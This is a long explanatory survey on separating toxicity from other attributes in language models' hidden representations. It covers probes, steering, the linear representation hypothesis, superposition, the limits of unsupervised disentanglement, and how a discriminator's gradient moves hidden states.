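# Separating attributes such as toxicity in the hidden representations of language models

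## Hidden representations, attributes and what separating them means

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. To do this, it turns the text into vectors, long lists of numbers called hidden representations, which reflect properties of the text such as its topic, sentiment or toxicity. Researchers have tried to arrange these vectors so that one property is represented separately from the others. Their usual test case is toxicity, meaning insults, threats, slurs and other abuse.

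If toxicity were represented separately from other attributes, a simple detector could pick it up while the model was still writing, and a small change to the vectors could reduce it without retraining the model. The change should also do less damage, leaving grammar and harmless sentences that mention a religion intact. But researchers use "separated" and "disentangled" for several different results, and often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

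### From a prompt to a hidden state

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that many of these experiments use, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two steps. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "bank" can change if "river" came before it. The second step, a small network called an MLP, transforms each token's vector separately.

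Neither step replaces the vector; both add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write a layer (leaving out some rescaling) as

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attention(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLP(h′ₗ)

where hₗ is the hidden state, the vector a token has after layer l. A hidden state is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This matters for control. When a researcher adds one more vector by hand during generation, a technique known as steering, the operation is of the same kind as the model's own.

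After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, which is high when the hidden state points in the same direction as that token's row. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. Moving the hidden state in some direction therefore slightly changes the probability of every possible next token.

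### Reading an attribute from the numbers

An attribute is a labelled property of a text, such as whether it is toxic or non-toxic, positive or negative, or about sport or science. Researchers test whether hidden states carry an attribute by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version. For a yes-or-no attribute such as toxicity, a linear probe computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state h plus a constant b, and predicts "toxic" when the result is above zero. The points where the result is zero form a flat boundary. If some flat boundary puts the hidden states of all the toxic texts on one side and those of all the other texts on the other, the attribute is linearly separable.

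*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) uses a typical method to train probes. A model generated answers of up to 64 tokens to toxic prompts, and a separate classifier scored the answers, with a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic. The experimenters averaged the hidden states over each answer at each of the model's 34 layers, and fitted one logistic regression per layer to predict whether an answer was toxic. Using one probe per layer is a sensible precaution, since *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) found that the toxicity direction rotates substantially from layer to layer.

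A discriminator is also a classifier that predicts an attribute, but its output is used to train or steer the model. In *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space*, Kwak, Kim and Hwang (2022) summed the hidden states of a text, used a single linear layer to predict from the sum whether the text was toxic, and trained a new block of the model to make that prediction easier. Their discriminator is called cooperative because the model is trained to help it predict correctly. With an adversarial discriminator, the model is trained to make the predictions fail, so that the attribute becomes hard to detect in the hidden states.

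A probe that scores well shows that information about the attribute can be extracted, but little more. A flexible enough classifier can score well by memorising, so *Excess Separability* (2026) requires a control, such as refitting the probe to random labels. The same paper cautions that a failed linear probe is weak evidence that the attribute is absent, because it may be present in a form that no linear boundary can separate.

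A probe can read an attribute accurately from the hidden state even if the model does not use that information. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) make this point with image models in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*. Any part of the hidden state that the output matrix maps to zero cannot affect the prediction, but a probe can still read it. The last layer of a language model rarely has such a part, because the vocabulary is usually larger than the hidden state. However, a probe can also read information in earlier layers that later layers do not use.

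A toxicity probe may also be detecting something simpler than toxicity. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced one probe's confidence largely to a few features in the earliest layers that respond to derogatory words. Some features influenced both this probe and a second one for "reasoning". For example, a feature that responds to well-formed analytic prose counted against toxicity and in favour of reasoning.

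### Where toxicity labels come from

The toxicity labels are based on human ratings. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, trained its Perspective API on human-rated comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Perspective is a free online service, open since 2017, that takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Researchers then use Perspective, or an open classifier such as Detoxify, to label far more text than people could read. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's public competition data, so its labels reflect much the same definition of toxicity.

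These classifiers score whole passages, but hidden states belong to tokens. To label individual tokens, *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) masked one token at a time and rescored the passage. It counted a token as toxic if masking it lowered the score enough.

The standard test is RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, built from English web text. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale, 100,000 in all, and cut each sentence in half to make a prompt and a continuation. The model under test writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, Perspective scores them, and two numbers summarise the result:

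- **Expected maximum toxicity:** take the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, then average over prompts.
- **Toxicity probability:** the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

GPT-2 scored 0.51 and 0.48 on prompts that were not themselves toxic, and 0.75 and 0.88 on toxic ones. Both measures are worst-case, and *Aya Model* (2024) notes that both rise with the number of continuations. If all continuations carried the same independent risk of being toxic, a risk of about 2.6 per cent each would produce a toxicity probability of 0.48, so that score does not mean that the model is toxic about half the time.

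Perspective's scores have weaknesses that affect nearly every result on toxicity. Gehman and colleagues compared their own judgements with Perspective's and found 88 per cent agreement on 100 web documents but 80 per cent on 100 texts by GPT-2, with the correlation falling from 0.83 to 0.65. Perspective was therefore less reliable on machine-written text, which is what the benchmark uses it to score. Gehman and colleagues read the score as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 241 papers in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a sample that was half toxic, unlike any real forum. They also found that annotators could mark a comment toxic for rudeness alone, although the published definition requires a likely effect on the discussion as well.

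Perspective's scores also changed over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the benchmark in February 2023, and the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676 although the text was the same. One detoxification method's expected maximum toxicity dropped from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent within months of publication. Comparing toxicity scores from papers of different years is therefore unsafe unless someone has rescored the outputs together. Such rescoring will be impossible after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as Perspective's last day of service.

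For work on separation, the classifier's most troublesome flaw is that it mixes attributes itself. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it names an identity. Similarly, Kwak and colleagues found that Perspective's "flirtation" score was high for sentences containing words like "women" and "her". A probe trained on such labels will learn the mixture, and if the same classifier then grades the result, nobody will see the error. Hartmann and colleagues document this circular use of classifiers across the field.

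A model that writes gibberish is rarely toxic, so researchers also report perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 50 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 50 tokens. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) still measures toxicity with a classifier and fluency with perplexity, and found that subtracting a toxic direction more strongly lowers toxicity and raises perplexity. But perplexity measures how surprising text is, and a polite reply to a vicious prompt is surprising even when it is fluent. Kwak and colleagues therefore think some increase in perplexity is close to inevitable. Human ratings of fluency are the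 better check where a study has them.

### Three things that "separated" can mean

- **Detection:** a classifier can read the attribute from the representation.
- **Removal:** the attribute is absent from the part of the representation meant to hold everything else. If a newly fitted classifier can still recover it there, the attempt has left leakage.
- **Selective change:** altering the attribute leaves the other attributes as they were. When it does not, the attributes are entangled.

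Detection is the easiest to show and does not imply the other two. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with toxicity along the arrow (1, 0) and mention of a social group along the arrow (0.6, 0.8), both of length one. A toxic text adds the toxicity arrow to the hidden state, a text that mentions a group adds the group arrow, and a text that does both adds both. We get the reading for an attribute by multiplying the hidden state by the attribute's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. The last column shows the group reading after an edit that subtracts the toxicity arrow from every hidden state.

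| Text | Hidden state | Toxicity reading | Group reading | Group reading after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Toxic, no group | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Group, not toxic | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Toxic and group | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

A cut-off at 0.8 sorts all four texts correctly on either attribute. But the edit, which is aimed at abuse, also lowers every group reading by 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The group reading of the harmless text that mentions a group falls from 1.0 to 0.4, below the cut-off, so the text is no longer classified as mentioning one.

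Adding (−1, 0.75) instead would lower toxicity by the same amount without changing the group reading, but choosing that edit requires knowing the group arrow. A real model has many other attributes to protect, and it may have more of them than dimensions, which is known as superposition. The damage also depends on how later layers read the hidden state. The original edit would not affect a layer that took group mention from the second coordinate alone, which is a good reason to test the model's output as well as its geometry.

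Removal can also fail because toxicity and group mention tend to occur together in the comments. Suppose we delete the first coordinate, so that every toxicity reading is zero, and treat the second as "everything else". Suppose also that, of 100 comments, 40 are toxic and mention a group, 40 do neither, 10 are only toxic and 10 only mention a group. Guessing "toxic" whenever the second coordinate is 0.8 is right 80 times out of 100, compared with 50 by chance. Making the arrows perpendicular would not remove this leakage, because it comes from the comments. In this small space, the only way to remove it is to delete the group mention as well. With 25 comments of each kind, the leakage disappears, but the edit still causes an unwanted change of 0.6. Removal and selective change can therefore each hold without the other.

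The gap also appears in real models. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known values for four attributes (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and ran them through two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Linear probes predicted their own attribute well and the others no better than chance. The team then used sparse autoencoders, networks that convert a hidden state into a longer list of features, most of which are zero. Most features tracked a single attribute, though each attribute was spread over about ten features. By the usual scores, the attributes looked well separated.

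Then they increased the best feature for each attribute and measured what else changed. They divided the intended effect by the sum of the unintended ones, so a score of 1 means the two are equal. The best average across their set-ups was 0.84. For the simplest autoencoder in Gemma-2-2B it was 0.25, so the side effects together were about four times as large as the intended effect. The features hardly interacted, since changing two at once had almost exactly the summed effect of changing each alone. In the two-number example, too, the effects of edits add up exactly, yet each edit still has side effects. The sentences were artificial, toxicity was not among the attributes, and the effects were measured with a probe on the last layer rather than in the text the models wrote. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against assuming that a feature that detects an attribute can be used to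 change only that attribute.

Research on toxicity provides several kinds of evidence, which bear on different claims. Theoretical work shows when attributes can occupy separate directions and how a discriminator's training signal affects hidden states. Some experiments train models to separate attributes, using autoencoders, added discriminators, or changes to the fine-tuning signal or the pretraining data. Others directly measure or alter the hidden states of trained models. Benchmarks and audits check what else an intervention changed, and they are the closest thing to a direct test of selective change.

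## Theory of how attributes are laid out as directions

The two-number example assumed that each attribute has its own arrow. This is the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that a model represents an attribute as a direction in the space of hidden states, and that the further a hidden state lies along the direction, the more of the attribute the text has. The idea goes back to word vectors of the early 2010s, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". It has since become the usual justification for probing and steering. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

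### When a direction counts as an attribute's direction

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gave the definition that most later theory starts from, which depends on which attributes can change on their own. Two attributes are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. Toxicity and mention of a social group are also separable, since people can insult someone without naming a group and name a group without insulting anyone. Toxicity and threats are not separable, because under the usual definitions every threat is toxic, so there are no non-toxic threats.

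Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, restates the definition compactly. A vector s represents an attribute W if, for every hidden state h, every positive amount α and every attribute Z that is causally separable from W,

P(W = 1 | h + αs) > P(W = 1 | h)

P(Z | h + αs) = P(Z | h)

The first line requires that moving along s makes the attribute more likely. The second requires that nothing separable from the attribute changes, so the definition includes selective change. A direction that a probe finds is not guaranteed to meet either condition.

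The reason lies in the last step of the model, where the probability of each token y is proportional to exp(h · r_y), with r_y the token's row in the output matrix. When we compare two tokens, the rest of the softmax cancels:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (r_queen − r_king)

Suppose that "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and all similar differences point the same way, and call that shared direction g. Then h · g is a linear probe for gender, so g is the reading vector for that attribute. The vector s, which is added to the hidden state, need not point the same way as g. Park and colleagues proved that s must have a positive dot product with the reading vector of its own attribute and a dot product of zero with the reading vector of every separable attribute. In the two-number example, the reading vectors were (1, 0) for toxicity and (0.6, 0.8) for group mention. The harmless edit,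 (−1, 0.75), has a dot product of −1 with the first, because it lowers toxicity, and −0.6 + 0.6 = 0 with the second.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests whether attributes correspond to directions in Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using word pairs for 27 attributes such as verb tense, gender and language. For every attribute except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between the paired words' vectors pointed in similar directions. Adding the gender vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five, but did not change the odds of "King" relative to "king".

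Toxicity is a harder case because few insults have a polite counterpart that differs only in toxicity. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out that even a tidy pair like "king" and "queen" is ambiguous, because the words also differ in their first letter and are adjacent ranks in a pack of cards. A swear word and its euphemism would differ in formality as well as toxicity, so a direction built from such pairs would contain both.

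### Why "orthogonal" depends on the inner product

Researchers often report that two attribute directions are orthogonal and take this as a sign of separation. Two vectors are orthogonal when their inner product is zero. The usual inner product is the dot product, which gave the readings in the two-number example, but there are many others.

Park and colleagues showed that training does not determine which inner product is right. If we multiply every token's row by an invertible matrix A and every hidden state by the inverse transpose of A, all the products h · r_y stay the same, and so do the model's predictions, but the angles change. In the example, suppose A has the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). It leaves the toxicity reading vector at (1, 0) and moves the group reading vector from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1), so two vectors that had a cosine of 0.6 are now perpendicular. In the new coordinates,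 we can subtract the toxicity vector without changing the group reading. In the old coordinates, this edit is (−1, 0.75).

A causal inner product makes all causally separable attributes perpendicular. It replaces the dot product u · v with u · Mv for a suitable matrix M, which also converts a reading vector g into a steering vector s = Mg. Finding M directly would require listing a huge number of attributes. Park and colleagues instead assumed that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of any two separable attributes are independent. Under this assumption and an arbitrary choice of scale, M is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the token rows, which anyone with the model's weights can compute. The assumption seems doubtful for toxicity, because many of the most toxic words in a vocabulary are slurs, which also name a group.

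The angles between attribute directions are weaker evidence for the theory than they first seem, and weaker than the steering tests. In LLaMA-2, most separable attributes were nearly perpendicular under both the ordinary dot product and the causal one, while in Google's Gemma-2B they were nearly perpendicular only under the causal one. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found the same pattern almost everywhere, including where the theory does not predict it. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular anyway, and as Lee and colleagues note, rescaling by the covariance can make random vectors nearly perpendicular without any causal separability.

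*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) generalises the point. A probe's weights and a steering vector are both lists of d numbers, but they transform differently when the coordinates change, so comparing them requires a choice of inner product. Angles and lengths depend on that choice, but whether two steering directions coincide and how many dimensions a set of them spans do not. At some places in a transformer, no fixed choice can be justified. For example, we can rescale the query vectors inside the attention step and rescale the key vectors to compensate, without changing the model's output. A claim that toxicity is "orthogonal" to dialect or topic therefore means little without a specified inner product.

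The same confusion affects a common recipe for steering, which adds the probe's weights straight to the hidden state. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call this a type mismatch and propose dual steering, which makes the move in a different set of coordinates. Let φ(h) be the average of all token rows, weighted by the probability the model gives each token at h. Dual steering looks for the new hidden state h′ at which

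φ(h′) = φ(h) + t g

where t sets the strength. They proved that, if some hidden state with the desired probe reading minimises the change in the next-token distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, then that state has this form. Suppose also that the vocabulary splits into pairs that differ only in the attribute, plus neutral words, and that one probability governs the choice within every pair. Then dual steering disturbs everything else as little as possible too. When they steered the small model Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verbs, plain addition leaked probability to the unrelated word "to", whereas dual steering moved it from "maintain" to "maintains". Toxic vocabulary does not split so neatly, so for detoxification only the first guarantee is of much use.

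These results all concern the last layer, where the hidden state is multiplied by the output matrix. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) also addresses that layer, and argues that directions form because softmax and the standard training loss promote linear structure. The proofs don't cover the middle layers, where most people intervene. Lee and colleagues report that probing and steering, including for detoxification, tend to work best in those layers, and that nobody has explained why.

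### More attributes than dimensions

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and language has far more attributes than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it causes interference, in which one feature looks like a faint version of others. Rare features seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm.

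Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, turned this into a score for a single attribute. With vᵢ the direction of attribute i, scaled to length one, its entanglement is the largest absolute cosine between it and any other attribute's direction:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Entanglement uses the absolute value because opposite directions interfere as much as identical ones. In the pentagon, every feature has an entanglement of 0.81, which comes from the two features furthest from it.

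A result known as the Welch bound limits how low the scores can go. If N directions share M dimensions, with N greater than M, then the largest entanglement among them is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) M))

For 12 features in 4 dimensions, the sizes Li and colleagues used in a toy experiment, this gives a lower bound of √(8 / 44), or about 0.43. A network may be unable to reach the bound, because that requires every pair of directions to have the same absolute cosine. This is impossible for 12 directions in 4 dimensions, where the largest absolute cosine is at least 0.5.

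The bound applies to the worst-placed attribute, so any one attribute, including toxicity, can avoid overlap. A network could give toxicity a dimension of its own and fit the other 11 features into the remaining three, which would raise the bound for those features only from 0.43 to 0.52. Superposition makes some overlap unavoidable, but training determines which attributes overlap, which is why Li and colleagues went on to vary the amount of toxic text in the training data. The bound is also very low in a real model. However many attributes there are, it never rises above 1/√M, which is 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. A shortage of dimensions is therefore a poor explanation for a cosine of 0.6 between toxicity and mentions of a religion. The two probably occur together in the text or in the labels.

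Small overlaps can still add up. Thirty other attributes at full strength, each overlapping with toxicity by 0.036 with the same sign, would shift the toxicity reading by 1.08, more than toxicity itself does. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) derives how many dimensions a model needs to represent m attributes when at most k are present in any one text. If later computation can use any method to recover the attributes, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to k. If it must use linear probes, the number grows almost with the square of k. In that case k² log m dimensions are enough, up to a constant, and about (k² / log k) · log(m/k) are necessary. Doubling m therefore adds few dimensions, but doubling k nearly quadruples the number needed. A linear toxicity probe should be least reliable on texts in which many attributes are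 present.

Garg and colleagues also identify which overlaps do the harm. Write aⱼ for the vector that attribute j adds to the hidden state, bᵢ for the probe of attribute i, and zⱼ for the strength of attribute j. The probe's reading is then

z₁(bᵢ · a₁) + z₂(bᵢ · a₂) + … + zₘ(bᵢ · aₘ)

so the products bᵢ · aⱼ need to be small for j ≠ i. The products aᵢ · aⱼ can be large without any interference. This is a real weakness of the entanglement score, which compares vectors of one kind with each other: it can be high although well-chosen probes read both attributes perfectly, and it changes with the coordinates besides. It works best as a comparison between models of the same design whose directions someone has estimated in the same way.

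### Why text without labels cannot settle the matter

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that an algorithm that is not given the attributes cannot find them by looking for independent causes behind a large body of text, unless assumptions are made about both the model and the data. If z is a list of two or more independent hidden causes with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z.

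The intuition is a rotation. Suppose two causes lie behind each text, toxicity z₁ and formality z₂, and both are independent and follow the standard bell curve. Plotted against each other they form a round cloud, which looks the same after a turn of 45 degrees. The turn produces new coordinates

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2

which are also independent bell curves, yet each is half toxicity and half formality. A generator that takes u, rotates it back and then writes will produce the same texts with the same frequencies. An algorithm that sees only the texts cannot know which pair is the real one, and if it is right about one pair, it is completely entangled with respect to the other. The proof does not depend on the cloud being round; it covers uniform distributions too.

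Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six disentanglement methods. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and without labels they could not tell which models were good. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that real data may have structure that favours the right answer. It lists labels, indirect supervision, and built-in assumptions, known as inductive biases, as possible solutions.

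Toxicity labels distinguish z₁ from u₁ and u₂ in the example, because z₁ predicts them better, but they don't determine how to represent formality. Suppose an algorithm finds z₁ correctly and stores everything else in a number w, which equals z₂ for non-toxic texts and −z₂ for toxic ones. Because the bell curve is symmetric, w has the same distribution in both groups, and no classifier can recover toxicity from it. Toxicity has been removed completely from w, but turning toxicity down while holding w fixed will still change a formal text into a casual one. Ruling this out requires labels for formality as well, pairs of texts that differ only in toxicity, or an assumption about how the generator uses w.

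### What sparsity can pin down

For language models, the most useful assumption may be sparsity, meaning that each text has only a few of the many possible attributes. A rotation breaks this sparsity. For example, rotating by 45 degrees turns (1, 0), a text whose only attribute is toxicity, into (0.71, −0.71), which has two nonzero values.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a uniqueness theorem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each hidden state is a sum of at most K attribute vectors with non-negative strengths, that the vectors are spread out enough for different sparse sums to stay distinguishable, and that the texts include many varied examples of every combination of K attributes. Under these assumptions, the description of the hidden states is unique among those with the same number of vectors and the same K, except that the vectors can be listed in a different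 order. A description with fewer vectors has to use at least twice as many of them for some texts.

The second theorem is closer to practice, since real text does not contain every combination of attributes. It concerns sparse autoencoders that are too small to represent all the attributes. If no attribute occurs only alongside another, an autoencoder with m features recovers any attribute that is common enough compared with all those outside the m most common. Toxicity is rare in filtered text, so a small autoencoder may have no feature for it. If two attributes always occur together in the data, adding more such data will not separate them.

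Peng and colleagues tested the theory by training autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on two large embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70 per cent of the directions found with 4,096 features matched a direction in every larger autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Between autoencoders trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 per cent of directions matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, an older method without sparsity. This is good evidence that some directions belong to the model and are not just artefacts of the method. The experiment did not test whether these directions can be used to control generated text, since embedding models do not write text.

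The theory also covers attributes that contain others, and the result there is less comfortable for steering. Let toxicity be the parent attribute, with strength z_p and vector a_p, and threats a child, with z_c and a_c, so that toxicity is present whenever a threat is. Then for any positive λ,

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λ z_c) a_p + z_c (a_c − λ a_p)

The two sides describe the same hidden state, and each feature is active on the same texts in both. But the vector for threats is a_c on one side and a_c − λa_p on the other, and subtracting these vectors would lower general toxicity by different amounts. Knowing where threats occur in the data is therefore not enough to decide what counts as removing only the threat.

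### When one direction is too few

Some researchers reject the idea that each attribute has one direction. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every attribute is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form is false, since GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle, and several models represent numbers on a spiral. The weak form is close to impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues recommend that researchers specify the model, layer, attribute and data set for each claim, and state whether the model uses the information or merely contains it.

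A circle lies in a plane, and Yao and colleagues argue that an attribute spread over a plane is still linear if we treat the whole plane, rather than any single line in it, as its representation. If toxicity takes up several dimensions, as later measurements inside trained models suggest, deleting one direction leaves information about toxicity in the others. Adding a fixed vector may also be the wrong kind of edit for a circular representation, since it pushes points off the circle instead of rotating them along it. If the representation is curved in a way that no small subspace captures, even deleting everything a linear probe can find may not remove toxicity.

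Other accounts add structure to the directions. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Park, Choe and colleagues, extends the definition to attributes without a natural opposite, such as being about an animal. This suits toxicity better than word pairs do, because non-toxic texts share only the absence of abuse. In their geometry, the vector from a category to a subcategory is perpendicular to the category's own vector, so one could in principle turn threats into milder abuse without changing the overall level of toxicity. But random vectors produce much the same right angles, so the finding is weak evidence that such an edit would work.

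Xiong treats each basic attribute as a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, and each concept as the region where several half-spaces overlap. These concepts form a lattice, an ordering in which any two have a most general concept below them and a most specific one above. The experiments used categories such as animals and foods, so applying the theory to toxicity is speculative, but it fits how people define abuse. An attack on a group is both hostile and about a group, so the concept occupies a wedge between two boundaries, which a single linear probe can only approximate. A sensible edit would move a text across the hostility boundary and keep it on the same side of the group boundary. Toxicity as a whole includes insults, threats and slurs, so it would be several wedges joined together, and the best edit would depend on which wedge the text was in.

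A linear probe can also fail because the researcher has chosen the wrong attribute. Lee and colleagues cite a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99 per cent. Toxicity as Perspective defines it may likewise be the wrong attribute to probe for if the model's hidden states are organised around something else, such as hostility towards the reader. How often a relation appears in the training text also matters. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, common relations, such as a country and its capital, are linear, while rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive, are not. A model trained on carefully filtered text may therefore have no clean toxicity direction.

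## Theory of how a discriminator's training signal moves hidden states

How a model represents toxicity in its hidden states depends on its training objective, and a discriminator adds a term to that objective. If the discriminator is linear, simple calculus gives the direction and size of that term's effect on each hidden state.

### The push from a single text

A logistic discriminator computes a reading z = w·h + b from the hidden state h and converts it into a probability that the text is toxic, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Let y be 1 for a toxic text and 0 for a non-toxic one. The usual loss is the cross-entropy

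L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so ∂L/∂z = −y(1 − p) + (1 − y)p = p − y. The derivative of z with respect to h is w, and the chain rule gives

∂L/∂h = (p − y) w

With a cooperative discriminator, the model is trained to lower the loss L, so each training step moves the hidden state h by −η(p − y)w, where η is the step size and w is the discriminator's weight vector. For a toxic text, p − y is negative and the state moves along w, while the state of a non-toxic text moves in the opposite direction. The two classes therefore separate along w, and the texts that the discriminator gets most wrong move furthest.

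For example, a toxic text has hidden state (1, 0.2) and a non-toxic one has (−1, −0.2), with discriminator weights w = (1, 0), bias b = 0 and step size η = 1. The toxic text has logit z = 1 and predicted probability of toxicity p = 0.731, so it moves by (1 − p)w = 0.269 × (1, 0) to (1.269, 0.2). The non-toxic text moves to (−1.269, −0.2). The gap along w grows from 2 to 2.54, and the loss on each text falls from 0.313 to 0.248.

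If the discriminator trains at the same time, its weights also move, by −η(p − y)h for each text. Each text in the example moves w by 0.269 × (1, 0.2), so together they take it from (1, 0) to (1.54, 0.11). This turns w slightly towards the line joining the two texts, so the next update to the hidden states will also have a small second component.

Training changes the model's weights, but this calculation treats the hidden state as if training could move it freely. If J is the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to those weights, one small step moves the state by about −η(p − y)JJᵀw. Because JJᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, the step never moves the text's reading in the wrong direction. However, it can also move the state perpendicular to w, and it moves the hidden states of other texts.

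Even the ideal push can shift group mention as well as toxicity, because it changes the hidden state by adding the reading vector w. Park and colleagues criticised steering for the same type mismatch, in which a vector for reading an attribute is used to change it.

### Neural collapse

The push never reaches zero, because p never reaches exactly 0 or 1. It also brings the readings within a class closer together. Two toxic texts with readings of 1 and 3 receive pushes of 0.269 and 0.047, so the gap between them narrows. There is no push perpendicular to w, so any shrinkage in those directions must come from something else, such as weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights.

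Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured the end of this process in image classifiers. They trained networks of three architectures on seven datasets, with weight decay, and continued long after the networks stopped making errors on the training images. The last-layer vectors of each class gathered at the class mean. The means, measured from their common centre, became equally long and equally spaced, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between any two of C classes. The classifier's weight vectors lined up with the means, and the classifier came to choose the class with the nearest mean. They named this pattern neural collapse.

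Toxicity has only two classes, so the class means are evenly spaced whatever the training did, because two means measured from their midpoint are always exactly opposite. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves more generally that whenever the centred means of C classes have equal lengths, their average cosine is −1/(C − 1) for any arrangement. The gathering of hidden states at their class means matters more for toxicity, but too much of it would damage a language model's predictions. If every toxic text had the same last-layer hidden state, the model would predict the same next word after all of them.

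Language models break the usual conditions for neural collapse. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, treated each possible next token as a class and trained small transformers, of 3.4 to 205 million parameters, on simple children's stories. The models had 29,233 classes and at most 1,024 dimensions, too few to space the class means equally. Some tokens were far more common than others, and the same context could have different continuations. For example, over half the sequences opened with "Once upon a time", and a comma followed in only about three-quarters of those. Despite this, larger and longer-trained models showed less variation within each class and more evenly spread means. But the output rows did not line up with the class means as the models grew.

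 Later work explains why the collapse stays partial. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) finds that gathering hidden states by next token is not what minimises the training loss when contexts have several possible continuations. Abrahao proves a lower limit on the spread for a pair of tokens. Let D be the average squared distance of the hidden states from their mean in contexts where one of the two comes next, q the average probability of one token rather than the other, R the largest allowed distance between their output rows, and I the information that the context carries about which one it will be. Then

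D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

If the choice depends on context, the states cannot be identical. In 13 of 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, 79 to 91 per cent of the variance in late-layer hidden states was among contexts with the same next token. In the remaining model, GPT-2 XL, the figure was 69 per cent and the geometry was unusually distorted.

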